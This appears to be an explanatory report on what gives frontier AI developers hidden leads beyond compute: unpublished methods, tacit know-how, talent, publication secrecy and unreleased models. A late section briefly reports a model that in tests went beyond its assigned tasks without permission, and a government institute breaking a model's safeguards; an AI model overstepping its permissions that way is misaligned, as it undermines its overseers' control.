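# Unpublished techniques, tacit know-how and researcher talent as hidden sources of AI lead

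## What puts one AI developer ahead of another besides computing power

Companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic develop the large AI models behind chatbots, coding assistants and similar products. A company that trains models at or near the best capability of the time is called a frontier laboratory. Training takes an enormous amount of computing power, or compute, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips. A developer with more compute can train larger models and try more ideas, so compute is a natural first indicator of who leads.

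Computing power gives only a first guess at which developer is ahead, because two developers with the same chips can end up with quite different models. One may use a training method the other has never heard of, employ engineers who have already watched several large training runs go wrong, or have researchers with better ideas. None of this shows up in a count of chips, which is often the best evidence outsiders have.

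### How developers make a model

A language model is a neural network, a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers that turn an input into a prediction. Developers first collect text and other material from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful content, and decide how much of each kind the model will see (the data mixture). In pretraining, the network predicts each next piece of this material, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on advanced AI, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

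The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but has not yet been adapted to a particular use. Developers adapt it through post-training. They train the model further on chosen examples, or let it attempt tasks and reward good answers, which is called reinforcement learning. The reward can come from people's preferences or, in mathematics and code, from a check that the answer is correct. Post-training needs only moderate compute but a lot of labour. It has also become more important. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute when the model is used, rather than from model size alone.

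Nobody knows in advance which network design, data mixture or reward scheme will work best, so developers test candidates on smaller models before they commit to a large run. Most of the money goes to this testing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, only 9.6% of it on the final training runs of released models. For Z.ai and MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. This is limited evidence, because the figures cover only three companies and have wide error bars. They also count dollars rather than operations. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs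 do, so final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of the computation.

Most of that budget buys knowledge of what works, and a rival that already had the knowledge could in principle avoid much of the spending. But producing the knowledge takes chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) argues that researchers must run experiments to develop and validate new algorithmic methods. Testing some of these requires large models, and testing others, such as better ways of splitting work across chips, requires many chips even without training a whole model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, quotes Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

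A developer's methods depend partly on its chips, so a chip count already captures a little of the difference in methods between developers. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI acknowledges that scarcity can also encourage new methods, because developers with little compute have a reason to gamble on efficient designs that a company about to start a far more expensive training run might not risk. On balance, though, it expects the developers with the most compute to find more of the new methods, partly because they can also pay for the best people.

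### Secrets, tacit knowledge and talent

People are involved in every step above. They choose the experiments, interpret the results, write the software that keeps thousands of chips busy and decide when an idea is ready for a large training run. But saying that a developer has "better people" can mean several things that are easy to confuse.

An algorithmic secret is an unpublished method that improves models and that someone could write down and pass on, such as an architecture, a training recipe or a data mixture. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the think tank RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note that some insights fit into a few sentences of conversation, while others take tens of thousands of lines of code. They found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easily its owner can protect it. For example, the attention mechanism,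 which is at the core of the transformer design behind most leading models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that people acquire by doing the work and cannot fully put in writing. For example, an engineer who has seen several large training runs through to completion might be able to tell a harmless jump in the error from the start of a failure. A memo from her would help others, but they would still lack much of what she knows. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues group this know-how with written methods, since a single training recipe may exist as code, as internal documents and in its developers' heads. That grouping is sensible for security, but it is better to separate the two when judging a lead, because someone who copies a file gets the method without the judgement.

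Talented researchers give a developer a lead because they can produce new methods, which matters more for its next model than for its current one. A commentary for the think tank Brookings reports one technologist's remark that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. It adds that the number has since grown, but that very few people can extend what a model can do. The figure is anecdotal, but the distinction is useful because many engineers could repeat a method that they could never have invented.

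A rival that copied every file on a developer's servers would have the developer's written secrets, though they would be of little use without the compute, data and engineers to act on them. The rival would have to learn the tacit knowledge through its own failed runs or hire people who already have it. The files also would not contain anything the developer's researchers invented later.

The value of these secrets is disputed. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* argues that AI companies do not have that much "secret sauce", since open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are not far behind closed ones despite less compute and worse data. This is decent evidence against a very large hidden lead in released models. It is weaker evidence about methods, because a follower can also come close by distillation, training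 its model on the outputs of a better one without knowing how the better one was built.

### Compute efficiency and effective compute

To compare these advantages with chips, analysts convert them into a quantity of compute. Compute efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. If a new method lets a developer reach the same capability with a third of the training compute, its efficiency has tripled. Epoch AI defines effective compute as the efficiency gain multiplied by the training compute:

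effective compute = compute efficiency × compute

Take two imaginary developers. A has 100 units of compute and an efficiency of 1. B has 40 units and an efficiency of 3.

| | Compute | Efficiency | Effective compute | Share of compute | Share of effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 100 | 1 | 100 | 71% | 45% |
| Developer B | 40 | 3 | 120 | 29% | 55% |

B has slightly more effective compute than A, although an observer who counted only chips would put B far behind. B leads whenever its efficiency is above 2.5. If A learns B's method and gains as much from it, A has 300 units of effective compute against B's 120, and B's share drops back to 29%. Compute share is therefore a good guide to who is ahead where methods spread quickly, but a poor one for as long as only one developer has them.

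The example depends on several assumptions, above all that a method's efficiency gain is the same at every scale. Epoch AI describes experiments that compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, an older network design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16 FLOP. Both budgets are tiny for a frontier laboratory, and the figure of more than 20,000 times at about 10^23 FLOP is extrapolated from far smaller runs. If B's method behaved like this, A would gain more than B from learning it, since A can train larger models. A method's gain can also shrink with scale. If B's gain fell from 3 times to 2 times in a full-sized run, B would have 80 units of effective compute and be behind again.

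Small-scale tests of new techniques can be misleading. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) measured compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to match a technique's benefit, on small language models. Methods that do not depend on scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5. Methods that do depend on it made the smallest models worse and only matched the baseline as the models grew. A developer who tested such a method on a small budget would probably have rejected it.

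The example also treats efficiency as the same for every task. When Epoch AI examined smaller models distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, it found gains equivalent to using several times as much pretraining compute on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and orders of magnitude more on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The usual calculations also leave out the compute that went into the teacher model, which makes the student look very efficient. If B got its 3 by training on A's outputs, it could follow A closely at low cost, but distillation alone would not carry it past A.

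A comparison of developers' research capacity has to separate the chips they use for research from those they use to serve customers. In 2025, OpenAI's compute was split roughly equally between serving customers and research and development. For example, developer A might have 100 units of compute and developer B only 40, but B's techniques might get three times as much from each unit. If A served customers with half of its chips and B with a quarter, A would have 50 units left for research and B would have 30, equivalent to 90 of A's.

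A developer's measured efficiency combines the effects of unpublished techniques, tacit knowledge and data. Epoch AI suspects that better data accounts for most of the progress that people usually credit to algorithms. The measure reflects researchers' talent only through what they have produced so far. Some of a developer's efficiency is also not specific to that developer, so *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) separates developer-specific technology from scale, progress shared across the field and the peculiarities of individual models.

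### A lead as a multiple or in months

B's advantage in method is a factor of 3. A lead can also be stated in months, as the time the field would need to make the same progress. Epoch AI found in its 2024 work on pretraining that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a factor of 3, which is about 1.6 halvings (log₂ 3), is worth roughly 13 months, or anywhere from 8 to 22 across the interval. Epoch AI also valued the transformer at almost two years of progress, a factor of nearly 8, and the Chinchilla scaling laws, a better rule for balancing model size against training data, at 8 to 16 months, a factor of 2 to 4. It cautioned that its statistical model could not reliably estimate the effect of single innovations.

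The rate may have changed since. In a 2026 newsletter, Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold, though it acknowledges that the evidence is poor. At tenfold a year, B's factor of 3 lasts under 6 months. It lasts 19 months at twofold and a little over 3 months at fiftyfold. A lead in months is thus much less certain than the multiple it is calculated from, and anyone who quotes a lead in months ought to say which rate they used.

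A lead measured in months this way also differs from the diffusion lag, which is the time between one developer's first use of a technique and its effective use by rivals. A rival could make up the factor of 3 by buying chips, without ever learning B's method. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in 2025, and at that pace tripling takes nine or ten months.

### Why observers count chips

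People who worry that AI could concentrate power in a few companies or states want to know who is pulling ahead, and chips are the input they can see. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains why compute is unusually visible. Large training runs need thousands of chips in data centres that use a lot of electricity, and most of these data centres are easy to find on satellite images. Chips have known specifications, and a single company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the advanced ones. While one developer is using a chip, nobody else can. A method has none of these properties, and once it becomes known, anyone can copy it at almost no cost.

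The paper rates compute high on detectability, excludability and quantifiability. On the same criteria, it rates algorithms low, low and medium, and talent medium, medium and low. Talent is hard to quantify because citation counts and similar measures are weak guides to what a researcher can do. The argument is meant for regulators, who need an input they can track and withhold. An input can suit that purpose very well and still be only a rough measure of who is ahead.

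Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Ownership is a poor guide to how much compute each developer uses, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips and much of the world's AI compute does not go to the top laboratories. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five frontier laboratories were using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. OpenAI had about 1.74 million and Google DeepMind 1.58 million, though DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere between 1.0 and 2.5 million. Anthropic had about 1.19 million, Meta's laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million.

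The gap between first and fifth is a factor of about 2.8. An efficiency advantage like B's would be enough for the fifth to match the first. It would do far less for MiniMax and Z.ai, which together spent less than a tenth as much on compute in 2025 as Anthropic did.

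## What laboratories stopped publishing, and when

Outsiders can count laboratories' chips fairly well, and for some years they could also read about the laboratories' methods. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*. Albergotti (2024), in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*, credits the paper's wide circulation with speeding up the development of large language models, including OpenAI's. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size (175 billion weights, also called parameters), the dimensions of its layers, the sources and proportions of its training data, and the compute used to train it, so a rival with enough chips could try to replicate it.

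This openness had limits. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 but kept the weights. It had released the weights of the earlier GPT-2, but *Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility of ChatGPT, DeepSeek* (2025) found little documentation of where that model's 8 million training web pages came from or how OpenAI had filtered them. According to Albergotti, openness also helped technology companies recruit, since they attracted academics partly by promising that they could keep publishing.

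### The GPT-4 report

OpenAI broke with this practice in March 2023. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as a transformer pretrained on public and licensed data, then fine-tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The report gives no further details about architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction, training method, "or similar". OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of large models, and said it planned to share more with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of transparency.

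OpenAI did publish one result that was valuable to rivals. Shortly after the training run began, it predicted GPT-4's final error from much smaller models, using a curve of the form

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is training compute, L is the final error in predicting the next piece of OpenAI's own internal code, and c is the error that remains however much compute is used. None of the small models used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, yet the prediction was accurate. A developer that can make such predictions can put more trust in its small-scale tests. But OpenAI plotted compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's and left out the methods that made the small runs so predictive. Rivals learned that accurate prediction was possible but had to work out the methods themselves.

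*Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) used that curve to estimate that GPT-4 had roughly 17 trillion parameters and was trained on 28 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), 20 times the largest dataset reported at the time. The estimate assumes that errors on code and on ordinary language are comparable, and that GPT-4 followed scaling laws from 2020 that later work had already revised. It was probably much too high, but OpenAI's report doesn't include enough information to confirm this.

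### Publication rules since 2023

The change had spread by February 2024, when Albergotti reported that leading AI companies were asking employees to keep their results secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers. Google had shared little about how Gemini, its most advanced family of models, worked. Daniel Zhang of Stanford told Albergotti that large technology companies still published many papers, but these were less likely to reveal how the most advanced models worked.

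Google DeepMind then tightened its formal publication rules, the Financial Times reported in April 2025. The report relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) summarises the new policy as a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals before publication. The embargo covered "strategic" papers on generative AI. One current researcher, quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now". DeepMind replied that the rules tell researchers early what they can publish, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year, according to Berkowitz in *Shifting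 Tides*. Both accounts can be true, since a company can publish hundreds of papers while holding back the few that would most help a competitor.

Laboratories also became less dependable about documenting the models they released. Google had promised at an international summit to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks, but it launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model. Google published a six-page card three weeks later, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).

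The trend toward publishing less has not been uniform. In November 2026, OpenAI published figures on its pretraining progress, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026).

### A closed report beside an open-weight one

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, still publishes detailed technical reports. The table compares its *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) with OpenAI's report on GPT-4. The comparison is imperfect because the reports are three years apart, but *Comprehensive Analysis* describes similar gaps in what OpenAI disclosed about its later GPT-4o mini, including the share of synthetic data in its training and details of its human feedback.

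| | *GPT-4 Technical Report* | *DeepSeek-V4* |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | A transformer, with no further detail | Number and size of layers, attention design, number of experts |
| Parameter count | Withheld | 1.6 trillion, with 49 billion active for each token |
| Training compute | Withheld | No total beside the training settings, but enough to estimate one |
| Data | Public and licensed data | 33 trillion tokens, with broad categories and some filtering steps but no proportions |
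| Reinforcement learning | RLHF, with no further detail | A named algorithm, the type of reward model and the formula for merging specialists |
| Failed experiments | None from training | Unstable training, a remedy that did not last and two that worked |

The figures in the table are for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of two models. It is a mixture of experts, a network divided into many smaller parts, only a few of which process each token. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per active parameter per token, which gives 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 10^25 FLOP, for pretraining. The estimate leaves out post-training and all earlier experiments. Outsiders can still use it to compare the model's results with its compute, but they cannot make the same calculation for GPT-4.

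DeepSeek is also fairly specific about post-training. It first trains separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, using Group Relative Policy Optimization, an algorithm that scores several answers to the same question relative to one another. It then trains a single model on text that model has generated, moving its predictions closer to those of more than ten specialists. A competent rival could attempt this from the description, but would still have to build the tasks and rewards.

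DeepSeek's account of what went wrong may be just as useful. The model's error jumped repeatedly during training, and going back to an earlier saved state helped only for a while. DeepSeek traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers and remedied them by using slightly older weights to choose the experts and by capping some values inside the network. It acknowledges that it does not fully understand why either remedy works. It also says that, to reduce risk, it kept many components that had passed early tests, which made the design rather complicated. Someone who copied the whole design would not know which parts mattered.

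Neither company gives the proportions of its data mixture. If data matters as much as Epoch AI suspects, DeepSeek has withheld one of its most valuable methods while publishing most of the rest. Downloading the weights would not give a rival the recipe for the data.

### Competition, safety and security

Competition explains most of these omissions. The items on OpenAI's list are largely what a rival would need to repeat its work or judge how efficiently it had used its chips. A six-month embargo also suits a company that wants a head start, but it would do little about a dangerous method, which would still be dangerous when the embargo ended. In 2024 Anthropic told Albergotti that it was committed to publishing all its safety research but held back findings on capabilities because of competition.

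The safety argument for withholding methods is that a published recipe could help a careless or malicious developer build a powerful model. This is a reasonable case for withholding a training method or data mixture, but a weaker one for withholding the parameter count alone, which a rival could use to learn something about cost but not how to train the model. Safety also doesn't explain some of what DeepMind reportedly withholds. Former researchers told the Financial Times that the company had become wary of papers that made Gemini look worse than its rivals, and withholding those comparisons doesn't keep a dangerous method from anyone.

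Security is harder to separate from competition, since a foreign government and a commercial rival would mostly want the same documents. Leaving a method unpublished also doesn't protect it from theft. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) reports that in 2023 a hacker accessed OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models. Withholding a model's outputs has a clearer security purpose. Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026) reports that OpenAI shut down a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning and attributed it partly to people linked to Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer. Hiding reasoning traces also protects OpenAI's lead, because they are good training material for distillation.

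### Safety research that stays inside

Developers also leave some of their safety research unpublished. *On closed-door AI safety research* collects accounts from current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished. In reply to a related question, OpenAI researcher Leo Gao said that most of the work relevant to existential risk is published, but added that he may be unusually good at ignoring pressure. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, met resistance on several projects. Another former OpenAI researcher found it much harder to publish work on a policy problem without offering a solution. Anthropic staff described a freer policy, under which teams weigh how useful a paper would be against the effort of writing it.

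These are a few personal accounts, and they partly conflict. According to the essay, laboratories do keep some safety research internal, but the reasons are much less certain. It suggests that most of it probably goes unpublished for ordinary reasons, because good papers take time to write and many engineering improvements do not seem novel enough. Some findings could also help people misuse models. There are also commercial reasons. A company might want to be known as the only safe one, or might prefer not to publicise a safeguard it considers too expensive to use.

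Safety and capability research are less distinct than a publication policy implies. RLHF began as a way to make models behave as people intend, and it later made chatbots commercially useful. A method that stops a model from cheating on its tasks would likewise make the model both safer and better at real work. Unpublished safety research can therefore be an algorithmic secret like any other, even if the only reason it is unpublished is that nobody has had time to write it up.

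### Models that outsiders cannot use

A developer can also withhold the model itself. According to AI Frontiers, staff test and refine every major model for months before its release. Developers keep some models back longer. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August 2025, it already had a better mathematical model, which had performed at gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems and which it did not intend to release for months.

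Laboratories have a competitive reason to delay releasing a model that can do the work of engineers and researchers. It helps its owner build the next model, and selling access would give rivals the same help. AI Frontiers mentions that Google engineers already had an internal coding assistant trained on the company's proprietary data. If such tools become much better than public ones, laboratories could use them to develop more secret methods.

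By late 2026 unreleased models were doing original mathematics. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about the distribution of prime numbers. The communities behind Lean, a program that checks proofs, and its library Mathlib said they had formally verified it, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* adds that an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of problems. The formal check is strong evidence that Alpöge's proof is correct, but weaker evidence of the model's ability, because it cannot show how much of the work was his.

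Both articles draw on *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources, some of whom described a debate over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had announced such a policy.

Outsiders mostly learn about hidden models when the owner chooses to show a result, and mathematics is convenient to show because others can check it. They might never learn about a model that was equally good at designing training runs. Rivals have unreleased models too, so a hidden model puts its owner ahead only if theirs are worse.

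Safety is a more convincing reason for withholding models than for withholding methods, though it is rarely the only reason. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos model to a small group of partners, saying it could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. iPress' *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики*, a Ukrainian version of a Bloomberg article, points out that Mythos was also expensive to run when Anthropic was short of compute, and that limited access makes distillation harder. Later that month OpenAI made a version of GPT-5.5 public, although it was almost as capable at cyberattacks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI relied on safeguards instead, and the UK's AI Security Institute broke through them in six hours of expert testing. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but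 the institute could not properly verify the final version. Anthropic may simply have been more cautious than OpenAI, so the two decisions do not show that its stated reason was a pretext.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra is clearer evidence. It cancelled the launch on the eve of its developer conference, a bad time to withdraw a product, after the model had gone beyond its assigned tasks without permission in tests. Xataka notes that OpenAI continued that line of research after cancelling the release. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November.

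Access can also differ between users of the same model. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 share one underlying model, but Fable has added safeguards for biology, cybersecurity and AI research and development. A test of Fable may therefore understate what Mythos users can do in those areas, which matter most for a hidden lead. Google at first limited Gemini 4 Argon to selected cybersecurity workers, and the published results came from Google itself. Two weeks later it announced a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, that outsiders could not yet use, as Zvi complained in *AI #192*. Epoch AI lists another Google DeepMind system, the AI co-mathematician of May 2026, as unreleased.

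Release delays can distort estimates of developers' efficiency. Suppose two developers are equally efficient, but one releases its models immediately and the other waits four months. If compute efficiency across the field improves tenfold a year, an observer using release dates will judge the second developer about 2.2 times less efficient than the first (10^(4/12)). That error is nearly as large as the 2.8-fold gap in compute between the first and fifth frontier laboratories.

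## Know-how that is never written down

A developer that published every method and released every model would still be ahead of a newcomer, because its engineers know things they have never written down. They could explain some of these things if they had time, but they may be unable to explain others.

### Skills that people cannot explain

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) uses the example of riding a bicycle. A cyclist knows how to keep her balance, but she usually cannot say how and may even be wrong about it. Polanyi explained this by separating what people attend to from what they rely on. The cyclist attends to the ride and relies on many small muscular movements, which she notices only through their result. If she concentrates on the movements, she rides worse.

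Polanyi thought recognising things works in much the same way. Medical textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but students can use the lists only after learning to recognise the symptoms at the bedside. An experienced doctor may be sure of a diagnosis without being able to name everything that led her to it.

He thought tacit knowledge could be partly uncovered. Someone who studies a skilled person's movements can identify some parts of the skill, and this helps in training. But he considered such studies always incomplete, since the learner still has to discover how to put the parts together. Tsoukas (2002) took a stronger view, that people can only display tacit knowledge in what they do and cannot convert it into anything else. The disagreement affects how long a company's lead might last. If engineers simply haven't written something down, the company keeps that advantage only until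 someone has a reason to write it, but the advantage could last much longer if they cannot write it down.

### Copying a laser

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. By the summer of 1971 at least seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed members of all seven, and of five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain. The laser was convenient to study because it was small and cheap. Anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days, and it was easy to tell whether a copy worked.

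Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and the sources included internal reports. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged people with a laboratory that already had a working laser. Four of the 12 knowledge transfers Collins mapped involved someone moving for a long period. People twice tried to learn from someone who had all the particulars but had never built the laser, and both attempts failed.

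Secrecy accounts for part of this. The early articles were mainly claims to have been first, and some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. But the laboratories with working lasers also did not know which details mattered. One of them passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A laboratory that tried to follow the equations found this impossible. Yet another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one had done so with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimated that cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 on this problem alone.

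Collins acknowledged that his case probably suited his argument unusually well, because the work was experimental and the field was too new for scientists to have picked up the relevant skills in their ordinary training. He also did not claim that building the laser from documents was impossible. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) studied a later case with a much longer delay. Russian scientists had measured the quality factor of sapphire, which describes how slowly vibrations in the crystal die away. Western scientists managed to repeat the measurement only in 1999, some 20 years later, and Collins attributed at least part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

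### Nuclear weapons design

A skill that is never written down could disappear with the people who have it. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if design stopped and the existing designers trained no successors, nuclear weapons would, in an important but qualified sense, have been uninvented. A country that wanted them again would have to reinvent much of the work.

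MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* has the fullest evidence, drawn from interviews that he and Spinardi held with nearly 50 current and former members of nuclear weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s the designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, based on well-established physics, but they still relied on their own judgement about which parts of a program to trust. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if the explosion came within 25% of it. New designers needed about five years to become useful. One designer tried to put everything into a classified textbook but could not.

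The designers had a motive to say this, since many of them opposed a ban on nuclear testing and it helped their case if computers could not replace them. But MacKenzie found that neither the minority who supported a ban nor the laboratories' computer specialists denied the role of tacit knowledge.

The spread of nuclear weapons also fits the argument, though less neatly. The Soviet Union received a detailed description of the first American plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had helped design it, and decided to copy it. The work took four years, slightly longer than the original project. Yuli Khariton, who led the design, recalled that his scientists still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. Britain, which had more than 20 people who had worked at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, took five years. Part of that time went on producing plutonium, and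 Britain had fewer resources than the United States, so missing skill cannot explain all of the delays.

Written knowledge seems to have been more useful for building the hydrogen bomb. Four countries followed the United States from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb, and three of them took less time than it had. Later programmes also benefited from knowing that a bomb was possible and which designs had worked. An AI developer gets similar help when a rival demonstrates a new capability, even if the rival does not explain how it was achieved.

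A skill can also fade without anyone noticing. The United States stopped nuclear tests for three years from 1958, and staff became more confident in their computer models while some of the older designers left. A test after the pause showed that staff had badly underestimated how ageing affected the weapons. The laboratories have tried harder to preserve their skills since full testing ended in the 1990s. Gusterson (2005) describes designers training successors on simulations and trying to interpret test data from the 1950s and 1960s. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* reports that the laboratories trained a new generation, but senior managers still believed the weapons' reliability depended on expert judgement.

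### Tacit knowledge in a large training run

AI developers rarely publish enough about a training run to show where this kind of judgement comes in. One exception is OPT-175B, which Meta trained on 992 chips and released in 2022 with the team's logbook. The model had as many parameters as GPT-3, and OpenAI had already published GPT-3's architecture. Many of Meta's difficulties therefore involved things it could not have learned from OpenAI's paper. The record is old, but few later ones are as detailed. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes the training of a family of smaller open models, mentions that developers have rarely released complete logbooks.

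Researchers first have to decide which small experiments to trust. A curve like the one OpenAI fitted for GPT-4 helps predict how low the error will fall, but researchers still have to choose which design to scale up. @Scale, a series of engineering conferences, announced a talk on how Meta built OPT-175B, and the first topic it listed was the limits of transferring results from small experiments.

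Published rules can also change after a run has started. The *BLOOM* (2022) team, which trained an open model of similar size, based its settings on its own experiments and earlier papers. During training, other researchers published revised scaling laws, which implied that models of this size needed more data. The team decided to train its large models on another 25 billion tokens, repeating some of the data. Anyone could read the revised laws, but they did not cover what to do with a model already partway through training.

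During training, the error sometimes shoots up, and engineers have to decide whether to wait, go back to an earlier saved state or change something. In *OPT* (2022), Meta's researchers describe going back and lowering the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step. Early in the run they also tightened a limit on the size of each weight change, from 1.0 to 0.3, and they tried several other adjustments. Anyone can copy these remedies now, but knowing which one suits a new failure is harder. Going back to an earlier saved state was not enough for DeepSeek-V4, so Meta's remedy alone would not have fixed the problem.

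Over about two months, hardware failures forced Meta's team to restart the run by hand at least 35 times and to take more than 100 servers out of use. The researchers estimated that the system also restarted itself more than 70 times. According to *OPT-175B*, an outside engineer's page on the run, the job was actually running between 52% and 59% of the time.

Failures of this kind are still the norm, according to *L4* (2025), a study of failures in training large models. It found that 74.1% happened during the main training process rather than before or after it. It also cites figures that a hardware failure wastes, on average, 1.5 hours of training and takes another 5 to 10 hours to recover from. At that rate, 35 failures would take up between 9 and 17 days. A team that can find a faulty server in one hour rather than ten gets more training out of the same chips without knowing any secret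 method.

Experience with one cluster does not fully transfer to another. The Salamandra team had the added difficulty of training on a new cluster that was not yet in regular use. It had dealt with software bugs in preliminary tests, so most interruptions came from hardware. Each time an error stopped the run, someone had to resubmit it by hand. According to the report, a standard feature of the scheduling software can automate much of this work. A more experienced team would probably have set it up at the start.

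Poor data is harder to notice than a broken chip because it doesn't stop the run. It makes the model somewhat worse, and researchers may never find out why. Someone who has read thousands of filtered documents and seen how earlier mixtures turned out may notice a problem the filters miss, a bit like Polanyi's doctor. Written reports help little, since even DeepSeek's leaves out the data mixture.

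Every team also learns from ideas it tried and dropped, which leave no trace in the finished model. According to *Lessons from OPT logbook*, Meta's team used ReLU, a simple function applied inside the network, because an alternative called swish did not work well for them with low-precision arithmetic. Someone who saw only the finished model might spend weeks trying swish. *ML Engineering* (2024), an online guide, calls training logbooks one of the best sources for learning about instabilities and choosing settings, but its list of public ones covers only 2021 to 2023. A laboratory that has made hundreds of such discoveries can avoid repeating the experiments, though its employees may not think of what they learned as knowledge.

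### Individual and organisational know-how

When an experienced engineer leaves, how much the company loses depends on whether colleagues share the engineer's skill. Collins and Evans, in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, distinguish tacit knowledge held in a person's body, such as the touch needed to handle equipment, from collective tacit knowledge. Training a model involves little manual skill, but a similar distinction applies between what one person knows and what a team knows. One researcher may be unusually good at judging which experimental results to trust. If she leaves, her employer loses that judgment unless colleagues have worked with her closely enough to acquire it, and her new employer gains it almost at once.

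Most of the know-how a large training run requires is spread across many people. The British bomb project shows what happens when only a few people leave such a group. The 20 or so scientists who came home from Los Alamos could list the bomb's components and explain how it worked, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that would hold molten plutonium without reacting with it, because none of them had done that job. Los Alamos had a technical staff of around 3,000 by the end of the war, so they could not bring all its skills back with them. A rival that hires a few engineers from a frontier laboratory is probably in a similar position. It learns what the laboratory does and a good deal about how, but it will run into practical problems that other people at the laboratory used to solve.

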